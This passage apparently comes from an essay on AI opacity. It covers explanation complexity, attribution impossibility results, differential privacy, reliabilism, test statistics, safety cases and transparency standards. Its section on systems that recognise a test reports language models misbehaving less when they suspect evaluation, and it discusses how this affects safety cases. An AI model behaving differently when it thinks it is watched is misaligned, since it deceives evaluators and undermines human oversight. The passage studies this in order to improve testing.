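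Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder for decision trees. A tree might first check whether an applicant has a steady job and then, whatever the answer, check whether she has missed a payment, approving her if she hasn't. Her path through the tree includes both facts, but her payment record alone is a sufficient reason. This is obvious in a tiny tree, but in a large one the same fact can come up on many branches. Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient reason is then *NP-complete*. A method that was always fast would also quickly solve a huge number of other problems, including some in scheduling and route planning, for which nobody has found such a method in decades of trying. Testing every set of facts would take too long, because fifty facts form about $10^{15}$ sets, and a computer that tested a million sets a second would need 36 years.

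The proof converts a known hard problem into the problem of finding the smallest reason in a decision tree. The hard problem is to choose as few points as possible in a network of one-way links so that every other point has a link from a chosen point. A fast method for finding the smallest reason in every tree would therefore solve this problem quickly too.

Even checking a proposed reason for a neural network's output is hard. If the reason mentions ten of 50 yes-or-no facts, checking it means ruling out exceptions among about a trillion combinations of the other 40. With a decision tree, a computer only has to follow the branches consistent with the reason. No such shortcut works for every neural network, because a network can reproduce any logical circuit.

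| Question about a decision | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of facts that would have to change to reverse it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Does this set of facts settle it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set that settles it? | Easy | Hard | Harder still |
| How many possible cases with these facts would get a yes? | Hard | Easy | Hard |

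"Easy" means that computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Hard" means that no method can guarantee this if certain assumptions, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, are true. Under a further assumption of this kind, Barceló and colleagues also show that the question about reversing a decision is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six.

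Linear models and decision trees are the standard examples of readable models, but at least one question about each is hard to answer. In the linear column, counting the cases is *hard* only when the weights are very long numbers, so a computer can do it quickly for an ordinary points table. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) adds another hard question about linear models, whether knowing a given set of facts would settle the output for every possible applicant and not just for one.

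The bank may be able to avoid these limits. The results concern the worst case, so any fast method would fail on some large trees, but the bank's tree may not be one of them. The bank also may not need the smallest reason. If every path through its tree has at most five questions, each path provides a sufficient reason with at most five facts, and an applicant is unlikely to mind that four would have been enough.

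A task that is hard for a computer can be easy for people, and the reverse. A linear model with a million weights is easy by Barceló and colleagues' measure, but nobody could read it. They acknowledge that readability depends on people and that their measure is not a final definition of it.

Researchers who look for circuits inside a network face a similar search, with about $2 \times 10^{27}$ ways to choose 12 parts out of 1,000. A large number of candidates doesn't prove the search is hard. Fifty facts in a points table form about $10^{15}$ sets, yet a computer can find the smallest reason by ranking the facts. Researchers also don't always need the smallest circuit. Gao and colleagues' circuit for quotation marks was useful because it was small and passed their tests, whether or not a smaller one exists.

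### What feature attributions leave open

*Feature attribution* is a common kind of post-hoc explanation. It takes the difference between a person's score and the average score, and divides it among the facts about her. If the average is 50 and an applicant scores 45, the explanation might be that her debts took off 12 points and her job added 7. She might conclude that she should pay off some debt.

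Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such a conclusion may be no better than a guess. A small example shows why. Suppose that a score depends only on how many credit cards someone has, and that each number from one to five is equally common. Two models could give these scores:

| Credit cards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
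| Model A | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Model B | 30 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 |

An applicant with three cards scores 60 in both models, ten points above average, so both explanations attribute +10 to her cards. A fourth card would raise her score to 70 under model A but lower it to 50 under model B, where she should give one up instead. She can't tell from the explanation whether to get another card or give one up.

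The theorem covers methods that meet two conditions. First, the contributions must add up to the difference from the average. Second, if the model simply adds up a separate effect for each fact, each fact must get the contribution it would have had by itself. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most popular methods, meet both conditions.

Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide whether the score rises or falls as a fact about the applicant increases. Let $a$ be the chance of a correct answer when the score rises and $b$ the chance when it falls, each for whichever model makes the method do worst. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

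$$a + b \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin gives $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$, so the attribution can't guarantee anything better than a coin toss. As in the credit card example, the proof takes two models that behave differently near the applicant and changes their scores for people unlike her until the attributions match. This only works if the models are flexible enough. Neural networks usually are, but linear models are not, and for them the attributions give the right answer.

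Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because this worst-case result might not have mattered in practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used attributions to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only small changes around the case being explained sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

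People have relied on such judgments in medicine. One study of cancer trials took attributions close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the comparison of patients' survival. That conclusion does not follow from the attributions, though Bilodeau and colleagues don't show that it is false.

Running the model again gets around this limit. Two runs, one with two cards and one with four, would settle the applicant's question. Other questions take more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would give a better than 90% chance of detecting the effect of a ten-pixel watermark on a model that reads X-rays, provided that the output can't change too abruptly. The hospital can do this, but a patient can't without access to the model. An applicant would therefore gain more from a right to have the bank rerun its model with different facts than from a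 list of attributions.

In the earlier example of missed payments and overdrafts, two equally accurate models could rely on different facts. If the bank ranked the facts by importance, a ranking faithful to the model might reverse when the bank retrained it, and a ranking that stayed the same would be wrong about one of the models. The bank can avoid this by calling the two facts tied, but then the ranking is incomplete. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a general version of this result. A computer has checked the proof, so an error in the reasoning is unlikely, but the assumptions may not fit a particular bank's data.

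*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the doubt to statements such as "you would have got the loan with €1,000 less debt". The paper calls an explanation *informative* if it narrows down the models the bank might be using to a less complex set. A set's complexity is, roughly, how well its models could fit random answers. The statement about debt fixes what the model does in two cases, the applicant's actual debt and €1,000 less. If we otherwise know only that the score changes smoothly, a flexible model could do almost anything elsewhere, so the set of possible models is as complex as before. SHAP explanations are similarly uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, but informative about shallow ones.

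The bank could make the statement informative by guaranteeing that small changes in the facts have only small effects on the score, or by giving an explanation that holds for everyone whose circumstances are close to the applicant's. Günther and colleagues consider explanations without such additions meaningless and doubt that they would satisfy the AI Act's right to an explanation. This goes too far in the applicant's case, since the statement about debt is still true of her. But an auditor who wants to know how the bank treats everyone else learns almost nothing from that statement, which gives Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations some mathematical support.

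### What future methods may find in data

Müller applies the term "deep opacity" to data rather than to models, because nobody can know what future methods will reveal in the data. He gives a benign example from neonatal intensive care. Hospitals used to discard most of the measurements from monitors attached to premature babies. When researchers analysed these measurements, they found signs of potentially fatal conditions before any symptoms appeared. Other data may contain patterns that the people it describes would rather keep private.

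Publishing only averages doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a company says that its 20 employees earn €3,000 a month on average, and that the average without Anna is €2,950. Anyone can work out that Anna earns

$$20 \times 3{,}000 - 19 \times 2{,}950 = 3{,}950$$

euros a month. Müller notes that certain combinations of queries can provably reveal an entire database.

Nobody can check a dataset against methods that don't exist yet. *Differential privacy* replaces this impossible task with a limit on how much one person's data can affect what anyone learns. Müller describes a survey that does this with coin tosses, a design known as *randomized response*. Suppose a researcher asks people whether they have ever missed a loan payment. Each person secretly tosses a coin. If it lands on heads, they tell the truth. If it lands on tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.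 If 40% of a large group answer "yes", and $p$ is the share who have really missed a payment, then

$$\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 0.4, \qquad \text{so } p = 0.3.$$

The researcher learns that about 30% have missed a payment without knowing whether any particular person has. Someone who has missed one says "yes" with a probability of ¾, and someone who hasn't says "yes" with a probability of ¼. In general, a procedure is differentially private with parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for any output $y$ and any two possible values $x$ and $x'$ of one person's data,

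$$P(y \mid x) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(y \mid x').$$

In this survey $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 3. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that Anna has missed a payment, or odds of 1 to 9. If he learns that she answered "yes", the odds rise to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. No future method can extract more information from her answer, because nobody recorded how her coin landed.

This protection makes the survey less precise. In a survey of 1,000 people, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, compared with three if everyone simply told the truth. The researcher would need more than four times as many people to make up for this. Repeating the question weakens the protection. If Anna answered it ten times with new coin tosses, the factor of 3 could grow to $3^{10} = 59{,}049$, so the researcher has to limit how often she answers.

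Differential privacy limits only what a person's own answer adds to what others can learn from the published output. Müller describes it as a guarantee that no method can lead from that output back to private data, which is too strong. If the survey found that most people in Anna's profession had missed payments, the insurer might suspect her even if she had never taken part. Differential privacy also can't protect data that an organisation has already published in full. And it doesn't suit a bank deciding whether to lend to Anna, because the bank needs to know her real debts rather than an answer randomised by a coin toss. It is useful for learning about groups, where people still can't know what future methods will find but can know in advance how much taking part could harm them.

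### A checklist for reading such proofs

Suppose a bank tells a regulator that Barceló and colleagues have proved that nobody can explain its neural network. The regulator should ask three questions about the proof:

1. *Does it cover the worst case or the typical case?* It covers the worst case. A program might still find small reasons for most of the bank's actual decisions in a few seconds, and the bank can test this.
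2. *Does it rule out only exact answers, or approximate ones too?* The proof concerns reasons that are exactly the smallest and have no exceptions. The regulator may be satisfied with a slightly longer reason that has few exceptions. If the bank fixes the facts in the reason, tries a million random combinations of the others and finds no exception, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million are exceptions.
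3. *Does it apply to every model, or only to a class that the institution could decline to use?* It is easy to find the smallest reason for a decision by a points table. If the bank could use one instead, the proof is beside the point.

A chatbot developer would have a better case if it cited Suzuki and Wang. Their inequality also holds on average over a task, and it covers every kind of model, so the developer can't avoid it by switching to another kind unless it accepts worse answers. But the inequality rules out only complete explanations, and a regulator may need only a partial one.

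## How to manage opacity that cannot be removed

A regulator who accepts that nobody can fully explain a chatbot still has to decide whether a hospital may use it. Doctors have long made similar decisions about drugs. They prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain. They had seen it work in a great many patients and cause bleeding in some, which gave them good reason to prescribe it in general and refuse it to certain patients.

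### Trusting a process for its record

Durán and Formanek apply this reasoning to computer simulations and call their theory *computational reliabilism*. It builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, but a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck. Similarly, a scientist who believes a claim because of a reliable simulation's results is justified in believing it, even though she can't check the simulation's intermediate steps.

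Goldman's theory doesn't require a researcher to show that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek expect her to have reasons for trusting the methods she used to test it. Schelling's model of segregation, for instance, starts by placing households at random. If the program that generates the random numbers is faulty, the results are worthless, so she needs grounds for trusting that program too. One can then ask what supports those grounds, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this ends.

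They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. A study by Marco Ajelli and colleagues, which simulated a flu-like epidemic in Italy in two ways, shows how these sources work. One simulation represented individual people, with their households and daily journeys. The other, called GLEaM, divided the country into a grid, linked each cell to its nearest airport, and assumed that people within a cell mixed fairly evenly.

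Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation checks that the equations fit the world. To verify an epidemic simulation, a programmer might set the infection rate to zero and check that nobody new falls ill. To validate it, she might compare its predictions with records of a past epidemic. A program that correctly solves the wrong equations can pass verification and still fail validation. Durán and Formanek consider both methods stronger evidence than expert opinion because the methods rest on mathematics.

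In *robustness analysis*, researchers build models with different structures and see which results they share. The two Italian simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but GLEaM predicted that a larger share of the population would be infected, by 5–10%. The timing therefore doesn't seem to depend on how much detail a model has about people's contacts, whereas the number of infections does. Durán and Formanek say that this gives good reason to believe the predicted timing. That claim is a little too strong, because agreement between two models tests only the assumptions on which they differ. Both simulations started from exactly the same initial conditions, so a mistake in those could have shifted both peaks together.

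A technique that has worked before brings some credibility to a new simulation that uses it. For example, Ajelli and colleagues estimated commuting between towns with a formula from transport research. But a good record in one field may not carry over to another. The formula might predict commuting well in normal times and badly during an epidemic, when frightened people stay at home. Failures are useful too, because later developers know what not to repeat. The software of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and its developers had included no independent safety mechanism to stop it.

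Expert knowledge can help distinguish an expected mismatch from a bug. Ajelli and colleagues had expected a 5–10% mismatch in the size of the epidemic because GLEaM assumes more even mixing. A novice might have wasted weeks looking for a bug. But expectations can also hide mistakes, since a bug that added 7% to the infections would have looked just like the expected difference. Durán and Formanek think expert judgment is weak evidence by itself, but they give it a larger role in climate science, where there are too few data for thorough validation.

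None of this requires anyone to follow the whole calculation. Newman would rather have better software than more trust in opaque software, but the two aims complement each other, because a clearly written program is easier to verify.

### When accuracy is not enough

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and groups the evidence into three types: technical performance, such as accuracy; how well the system fits established scientific knowledge; and how well it withstands outside scrutiny, such as attempts to replicate its results.

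Durán's main example shows why he needs the second type. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, using about 1,850 ID photos. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which means that, given one random person from each group, it would pick out the criminal about 95% of the time. (Durán describes this as classifying 95% of faces correctly, which isn't quite the same.) When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and trained the network again, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had evidently found a real difference between the two sets of photos.

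But they had no good reason to think the difference was related to a tendency to commit crimes. It might have come from people's expressions, or from whom the police choose to arrest. No theory of crime links it to the distance between someone's eyes, so a police force should refuse to use the network despite its score. More tests on photos from the same sources would not change this.

*Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado, 2024) names several difficulties for the theory, including the question of whether one can judge a tool's reliability without considering what is inside it, and the opacity of the tool's errors. The second is a serious practical problem because a good track record gives a hospital a reason to use an opaque system but doesn't help anyone find the cause when the system makes a mistake.

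### What a clean test record supports

Suppose a system fails in a share $p$ of cases. The chance that it passes $n$ independent tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we can set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so } p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This gives an upper limit with 95% confidence. After 300 clean tests, the bank can claim that its system fails in fewer than about 1% of cases, and after 3,000, fewer than 0.1%. To claim fewer than one in a million, it needs about three million clean tests, which would take 5.7 years at one a minute, day and night. A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

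Even a limit of 0.1% allows up to 1,000 mistakes among a million applicants. It also depends on four assumptions:

- *The test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will face.* A bank that tests only on its existing customers learns little about new ones.
- *The tests are independent.* If a tester rewords each of ten questions 300 times, she has 3,000 tests on paper but perhaps little more evidence than ten would provide. Ten clean tests support only a limit of about 26%.
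- *The tester notices every failure.* If she misses half of them, the limit doubles to $6/n$.
- *The system stays the same.* Developers often update medical AI systems, a practice that *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) examines. Strictly speaking, each update sends the count back to zero, unless the developer can show that it affects only certain cases.

A developer can sometimes get past this limit with other knowledge. If engineers can prove that a program never gives more than a certain dose, the hospital doesn't need millions of tests to rule out an overdose. This is a good reason to put a simple, readable check around an opaque system.

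### Rare but serious mistakes

Suppose a program recommends ten times the right dose for patients with a condition that affects one patient in 100,000. If a hospital tests the program on 3,000 random patients, there is a 97% chance that none of them has the condition. In that case, assuming it makes no other mistakes, the program will pass every test and then recommend overdoses for about ten of its first million patients.

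Humphreys objects to reliabilism, arguing that a sufficiently serious error can be a reason to stop trusting a system even if it hardly affects the overall success rate. Durán, in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that one should find out which piece of evidence for the system's reliability was missing or unsuitable. NarxCare, a program that assesses people's use of prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman named Kathryn as a drug user who shopped around for prescriptions, because the records listed her pets' medicines under her name. Nobody had checked that the program could distinguish pets' prescriptions from their owner's. A developer can add that check without giving up the program.

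Durán also suggests running the program again under similar conditions. An error that recurs is probably systematic, while one that doesn't may have been bad luck, such as a momentary hardware fault, and need not count against the program.

These are sensible ways to investigate a mistake, but they come too late to help Kathryn. They also make the theory rather hard to refute, because after any failure someone can say that some evidence was missing. The hospital needs to know beforehand whether it has enough evidence. It can at least weigh mistakes by the harm they do instead of counting them, and test the program on unusual patients instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. Such tests work only for rare conditions that doctors have thought of.

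### Changed conditions

In 1996 the Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance system used software from the older Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The software stored the rocket's sideways speed in a format that could not hold a number above 32,767. Ariane 5 flew differently, so the figure exceeded that limit and the rocket veered off course. More flights of Ariane 4 would not have revealed the problem, because the figure would have stayed within the limit.

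Machine learning has the same problem. A system that recognises faces well may fail when people wear masks. Durán mentions IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments and had some success in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to what local doctors thought best. The doctors may sometimes have been wrong, but we can't tell whether they were from Watson's record in the United States.

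Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions for trusting an opaque method in astronomy. Its training data should cover a wide range of physical possibilities, and researchers should keep track of any biases they introduce. They should also test the method in an area that other methods have already explored. To use it in a new area, they need independent methods that give the same result.

A case from cosmology shows why the range of training data matters. A model trained on galaxies from one set of simulations could use a single galaxy to estimate the density of matter in the universe to within about 10%. It failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations, and its opacity made it hard for researchers to find out why.

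The fourth condition is hard to meet because methods that look independent often aren't. PRIMO, a method that sharpens images of black holes, produced a clearer picture of the one in the galaxy M87. But it used the same telescope data as the original image, along with an estimate of the black hole's mass that came partly from that image. So the two pictures would probably have matched in some features even if the original was inaccurate in those features.

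### Systems that recognise a test

Unlike a rocket, a language model may behave differently because it is being tested. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported on an attempt to train models not to take harmful actions in secret. The training greatly reduced such actions in tests, but the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and they misbehaved less when they thought so. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred only because the models suspected they were being tested. Ordinary further training also made the models more likely to recognise tests.

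The problem has persisted in newer models. According to Anthropic's February 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo found that the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo could learn little about its real tendencies without much more work. Models may also recognize tests without mentioning it, since the Jacobian lens has picked up signs of test recognition inside Claude.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.1% of the tests they run. Running more tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong figure. Testers can make their cases look more like real use, or build them from records of real use, but then they have to show that the model can't tell the difference. This is hard because a model might notice something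 that no person would.

### Limiting the damage

When an institution can't show through testing that mistakes are rare enough, it can still make them less harmful. Doboszewski and Elder describe a project to find asteroid trails in images from the Hubble Space Telescope. More than 11,000 volunteers found 1,488 trails, and researchers used their answers to train an opaque classifier, which then searched the full archive. It reported 2,487 new trails, of which the researchers confirmed 1,701, or 68%. It would be unacceptable to arrest people based on such a classifier, but here the unconfirmed reports only took up some of the researchers' time. However, checking the reports couldn't reveal how many trails the classifier had missed.

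The simplest measure is to restrict what people may use the system for. If a bank has tested its network only on loans below €1,000 to people with regular salaries, it could let the network decide those cases and send everyone else to a loan officer. Such a restriction deals with changed conditions only if someone notices the change. It's easy to write a rule that sends anyone in a mask to a human guard, but much harder to write one for a recession that has just begun.

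*Staged release* limits how many people a mistake can reach before anyone discovers it. If a system fails once in 1,000 cases, a bank that starts with 1,000 customers has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure, and one that starts with 3,000 has a 95% chance. This works for mistakes that show up quickly, but a bad lending model may go undetected for years because borrowers take years to default. Staged release also offers little protection if a single failure could be catastrophic, or if the release can't be undone, as when a developer publishes a model's weights.

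Monitoring continues the testing in real use, on the cases the model is used to decide. But the bank also has to find out whether each decision was right, and if its model refuses a reliable applicant, the bank never sees her repay the loan. The bank can find such mistakes by lending to a random 1% of the people the model would refuse. If the model would refuse 20,000 people a year, that is 200 loans. If 190 of those people repay, the model is too strict. The bank has to pay for the defaults, and a hospital could not ethically run the same kind of test by withholding treatment it thought a patient needed.

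An appeal to a human helps most when the person has information that the system lacks. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* gives the example of a security system that flags an unarmed man as a threat. A guard checks the video, sees that the man has no weapon and does nothing. If the same system controlled an autonomous weapon, there might be nobody to stop it. But Wood and Rebera warn that involving a human doesn't guarantee control. Nobody can react fast enough to supervise high-speed trading, and people tend to defer to machines.

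Appeals also need staff. If 2,000 of the bank's 20,000 refused applicants appeal and each case takes half an hour, the reviews take 1,000 hours. Appeals don't catch mistakes in people's favour either, since hardly anyone complains about getting a loan they can't afford.

Opaque systems are safer to use for decisions that people can reverse. A fraud filter that wrongly blocks a card inconveniences the customer, but the bank can unblock the card after a phone call. A judge can release a man whom a risk score helped to put in prison but can't give him back the months he spent there. An institution can often choose the more reversible option, for example by letting the filter delay a suspicious payment for an hour instead of closing the customer's account.

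Liability compensates people after a mistake and gives the operator a reason to prevent the next one. But if an injured patient has to prove exactly how a neural network went wrong, opacity may protect the company responsible. A law can avoid this by making the company pay for certain kinds of harm its system causes, whether or not anyone can show what the company did wrong. The patient would still have to prove that the system caused the harm. Liability is also a poor safeguard against the worst cases, because a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

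### Putting the evidence into a safety case

OpenAI proposed safety cases for AI in September 2026. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Engineers have used them for years in industries such as nuclear power and railways. A bank's safety case for its fraud filter might go like this:

1. The filter wrongly blocks fewer than one payment in 1,000, as 3,000 clean tests on a random sample of legitimate payments show.
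2. A customer can get a blocked payment released within an hour, as the call centre's records show.
3. The bank will notice within a day if the rate of mistakes doubles, as a trial with planted mistakes shows.
4. A delay of an hour rarely does serious harm.
5. So the filter is safe enough for ordinary payments.

Writing the argument out makes its gaps easier to see. Step 4 has no evidence behind it, and a regulator might reject it for payments to hospitals. The bank could then exclude those payments from the filter.

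A safety case fails if any premise it needs is false. If it needs four premises and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%. The AI company usually writes the case and has an interest in its conclusion, so someone independent should try to refute it. Evaluators who work inside AI companies would be well placed to do this if they could publish their findings.

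A safety case for a language model will probably need the premise that the model behaves in use as it did in testing. If the model can recognise tests, this premise needs evidence most. The developer could try to do without it by showing that limits on the model's access would prevent serious harm even if the model tried to cause it. This becomes harder to show as models become more capable and companies give them more access.

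### What a post-hoc explanation adds

An explanation can reveal that a system gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. In one experiment, a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies partly by the snow in the background. If all the test photos had shown wolves in snow and huskies on grass, it might have labeled them all correctly, but an explanation that highlighted the snow would have revealed the flaw.

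Sullivan's *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* discusses a more troubling case. Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski trained a network to guess people's sexual orientation from photos, and hoped that its success would support a theory that hormones before birth affect both orientation and face shape. *Saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output, showed that the network relied heavily on features such as make-up and hairstyle. The network's success therefore gave the theory much less support than its accuracy suggested.

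In both examples, the explanation gives people a reason to distrust a system and an idea of what to test next. It gives them a much weaker reason to trust one. An explanation that highlights a wolf's ears doesn't rule out that the snow matters in other photos, and common attribution methods can be no better than random guessing on some questions. If a hospital has run 3,000 clean tests, adding 3,000 reassuring explanations doesn't lower the upper limit those tests put on the failure rate.

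Some explanations aren't meant to be accurate. *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (Sullivan, 2022) considers the short messages Amazon shows with its product recommendations, such as that other customers bought the same items. If Amazon wants these messages to increase trust or sales, it can try several and keep the most effective one, whether or not that message describes how the system works. A bank could choose its explanations for refused applicants in the same way, to reduce appeals. A regulator should therefore ask how the bank chose its explanations and test them by changing the facts they mention and running the model again.

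### How much transparency the stakes call for

Sullivan argues that people need more evidence about a model when a mistake would do more harm. She compares Wang and Kosinski's network with one that identifies melanoma from photos of moles. The two are about equally opaque, but doctors already know that a mole's appearance is a sign of melanoma, whereas the link between face shape and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial. She calls this lack of outside evidence *link uncertainty*. Mistakenly accepting that link could also do great harm, since people have used similar theories about faces to justify racism and eugenics, and gay people face discrimination around the world.

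When the stakes are higher, she therefore thinks researchers need stronger outside evidence that the patterns in the model exist in the world, and stronger evidence that their explanation of the model describes what it does. If an accurate method of explanation takes far more computing power than a rough one, they should still use it in the case of sexual orientation, but they needn't for a model that reads handwritten numbers.

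A study of models for deciding which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital shows the danger of lacking such evidence. An opaque neural network predicted the risk of death most accurately. When researchers trained a readable model on the same data, it predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, but only because hospitals put them straight into intensive care. Sending them home on the model's advice could have killed them. The researchers inferred that the network had probably learned the same pattern, and kept it out of use. Testing it on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the mistake, because those with asthma would have received intensive care too.

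The kind of explanation people need also depends on the decision. Sullivan imagines a model that uses postcodes to predict cancer and compares it with COMPAS, which critics have accused of using postcodes to predict crime. A doctor can reasonably invite a patient for screening because people in her area often get cancer, perhaps from old industrial pollution. A prisoner who is refused parole because people from his area often reoffend can reasonably object that he is being judged by what other people did. The statistics may be equally good in both cases, but the parole board owes the prisoner a reason that is about him in particular.

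Sullivan's argument about evidence covers only the use of models to explain and understand the world. She leaves open whether it also applies when people use a model to make decisions, and even suggests that high stakes might sometimes reduce the need for transparency. This is plausible in an emergency. If good trials showed that an opaque system detected heart attacks more reliably than any doctor, waiting for an explanation before using it would cause avoidable deaths.

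The parole case is different because the prisoner can demand more than reliability. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) argues that where a decision needs a moral justification, a reliable model doesn't provide it, and institutions have to surround the model's output with robust human processes. A parole board could use a risk score as one piece of evidence, for example, but would have to hear the prisoner and give its own reasons. These processes have to influence the decision, because the prisoner is no better off if the board follows the score in 99% of cases and writes its reasons afterwards.

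### Whether machines should meet a higher standard than people

Human decisions are partly opaque too. A loan officer may sincerely say that she refused an applicant because of his debts, even though she would have approved a more charming man with the same debts.

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that it is a double standard to demand much more explanation from algorithms than from people. People explain a decision by saying what they believed and what they wanted to achieve, and courts don't ask judges for an account of their neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think that if such reasons are good enough from a judge, similar reasons should generally be good enough from an algorithm, and that anyone who demands to see its inner workings is asking for something we have never had from people.

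In *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022), Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard, arguing that some situations, including some in automated driving, call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. In these situations, an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals may not be enough, and people may need one that refers to the algorithm's design. Suppose stickers on a stop sign cause a self-driving car to ignore it. "The car believed there was no stop sign" may be a fair description, but it doesn't help engineers prevent the next accident. Human drivers rarely make this mistake, and if one did, we could ask her what she saw.

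There are other reasons to treat people and networks differently. A bank with 500 loan officers has 500 sets of prejudices, which may partly cancel out, and an applicant whom one officer refuses can try another. If the bank replaces the officers with one model, every applicant faces the same prejudices. People also know how other people go wrong, for example through tiredness or favouritism, and institutions have developed safeguards against these failings over centuries. Both have far less experience with networks.

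Zerilli and colleagues are right that human explanations set a low bar, and an opaque model may well be better than the person it would replace. But a model is much easier to test than a person. A bank can rerun it on the same application with only the applicant's sex changed, which it can't do with a loan officer. It therefore makes sense to demand more testing of a model than of a person. Whether to demand more explanation depends on what someone would do with it. Engineers who have to repair a car need an account of its design, while a passenger deciding whether to get in may only need its accident record.

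A comparison of overall records doesn't settle what to do when a person and a machine disagree. Computational reliabilism seems to suggest following whichever is more reliable, but *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* concludes that the theory is not yet enough to resolve such disagreements. Suppose a doctor and an AI system each examine 1,000 scans:

| | System right | System wrong |
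|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 850 | 50 |
| Doctor wrong | 70 | 30 |

The system is right 92% of the time and the doctor 90%. If the hospital always follows the system, it will get 920 of 1,000 scans right. But the two disagree on 120 of those scans, and the system is right on only 70 of them, or 58%. If the hospital could tell which of them to believe each time, it would get 970 right.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes treating how well people and AI systems complement each other as a further sign of whether their joint decisions are reliable. The hospital can measure this without inspecting how the system works internally. It could record every disagreement between the doctor and the system, along with the outcome, and might find that the doctor is usually right about patients with old injuries and the system about very small tumours.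 It would then have reason to follow one or the other in a particular case, even if neither could fully explain the decision.

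## Choosing remedies by the source of the opacity

People who treat removable opacity as fundamental excuse secrecy and poor design. Those who make the opposite mistake pay for disclosures that nobody can use, and may trust a system more just because someone has published documents about it. Regulators may be tempted to rely on disclosure anyway, because ordering a company to publish a document is cheaper than checking what its system does.

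### Mistaking a choice for a limit

*The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) makes the main case against excusing opacity as inevitable. Every system has people who built or bought it for a purpose and decided it was good enough. Outsiders can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives the team considered, why it rejected them, and how it knows the finished system meets the requirements. They can also measure the system's inputs, outputs, and effects on people. Kroll concludes that no system is wholly inscrutable. When people can't examine one, he blames the power of those who control it, or careless engineering that he would call malpractice.

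One of Kroll's examples is a model that learns that well-dressed people are more creditworthy. The pattern may be real, because clothes correlate with income, but good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and an applicant could borrow a suit. Kroll thinks a proper review would reject this model. The reviewers would have to know what the model is for and which facts it relies on, but they wouldn't have to follow every calculation.

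Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, takes nearly the opposite view, that the opacity of modern AI is structural and lasting. Tran argues that such systems choose their outputs partly by chance, so nobody can reproduce those outputs. Kroll had already answered that developers can make any system reproducible, even one that needs randomness. A bank could save the random numbers and settings behind each answer and use them to run it again, though this takes some engineering in a large system. Tran also argues that markets and governments reward performance over explanation. They do, but a law can change what companies gain from opacity, so this part of the opacity is unlikely to be fundamental. Tran also observes that companies present secrecy as a necessary safeguard when it is a competitive asset as well.

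In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) explain why regulators shouldn't take claims of technical opacity at face value. They treat public agencies, and in some contexts companies, as agents of the public with interests of their own. Opacity can hide these agents' bias or lack of effort. Whoever makes the decisions also chooses the algorithm, and so controls how opaque it is. Even when nobody can understand how the model works, disclosing its objectives and training data allows useful scrutiny.

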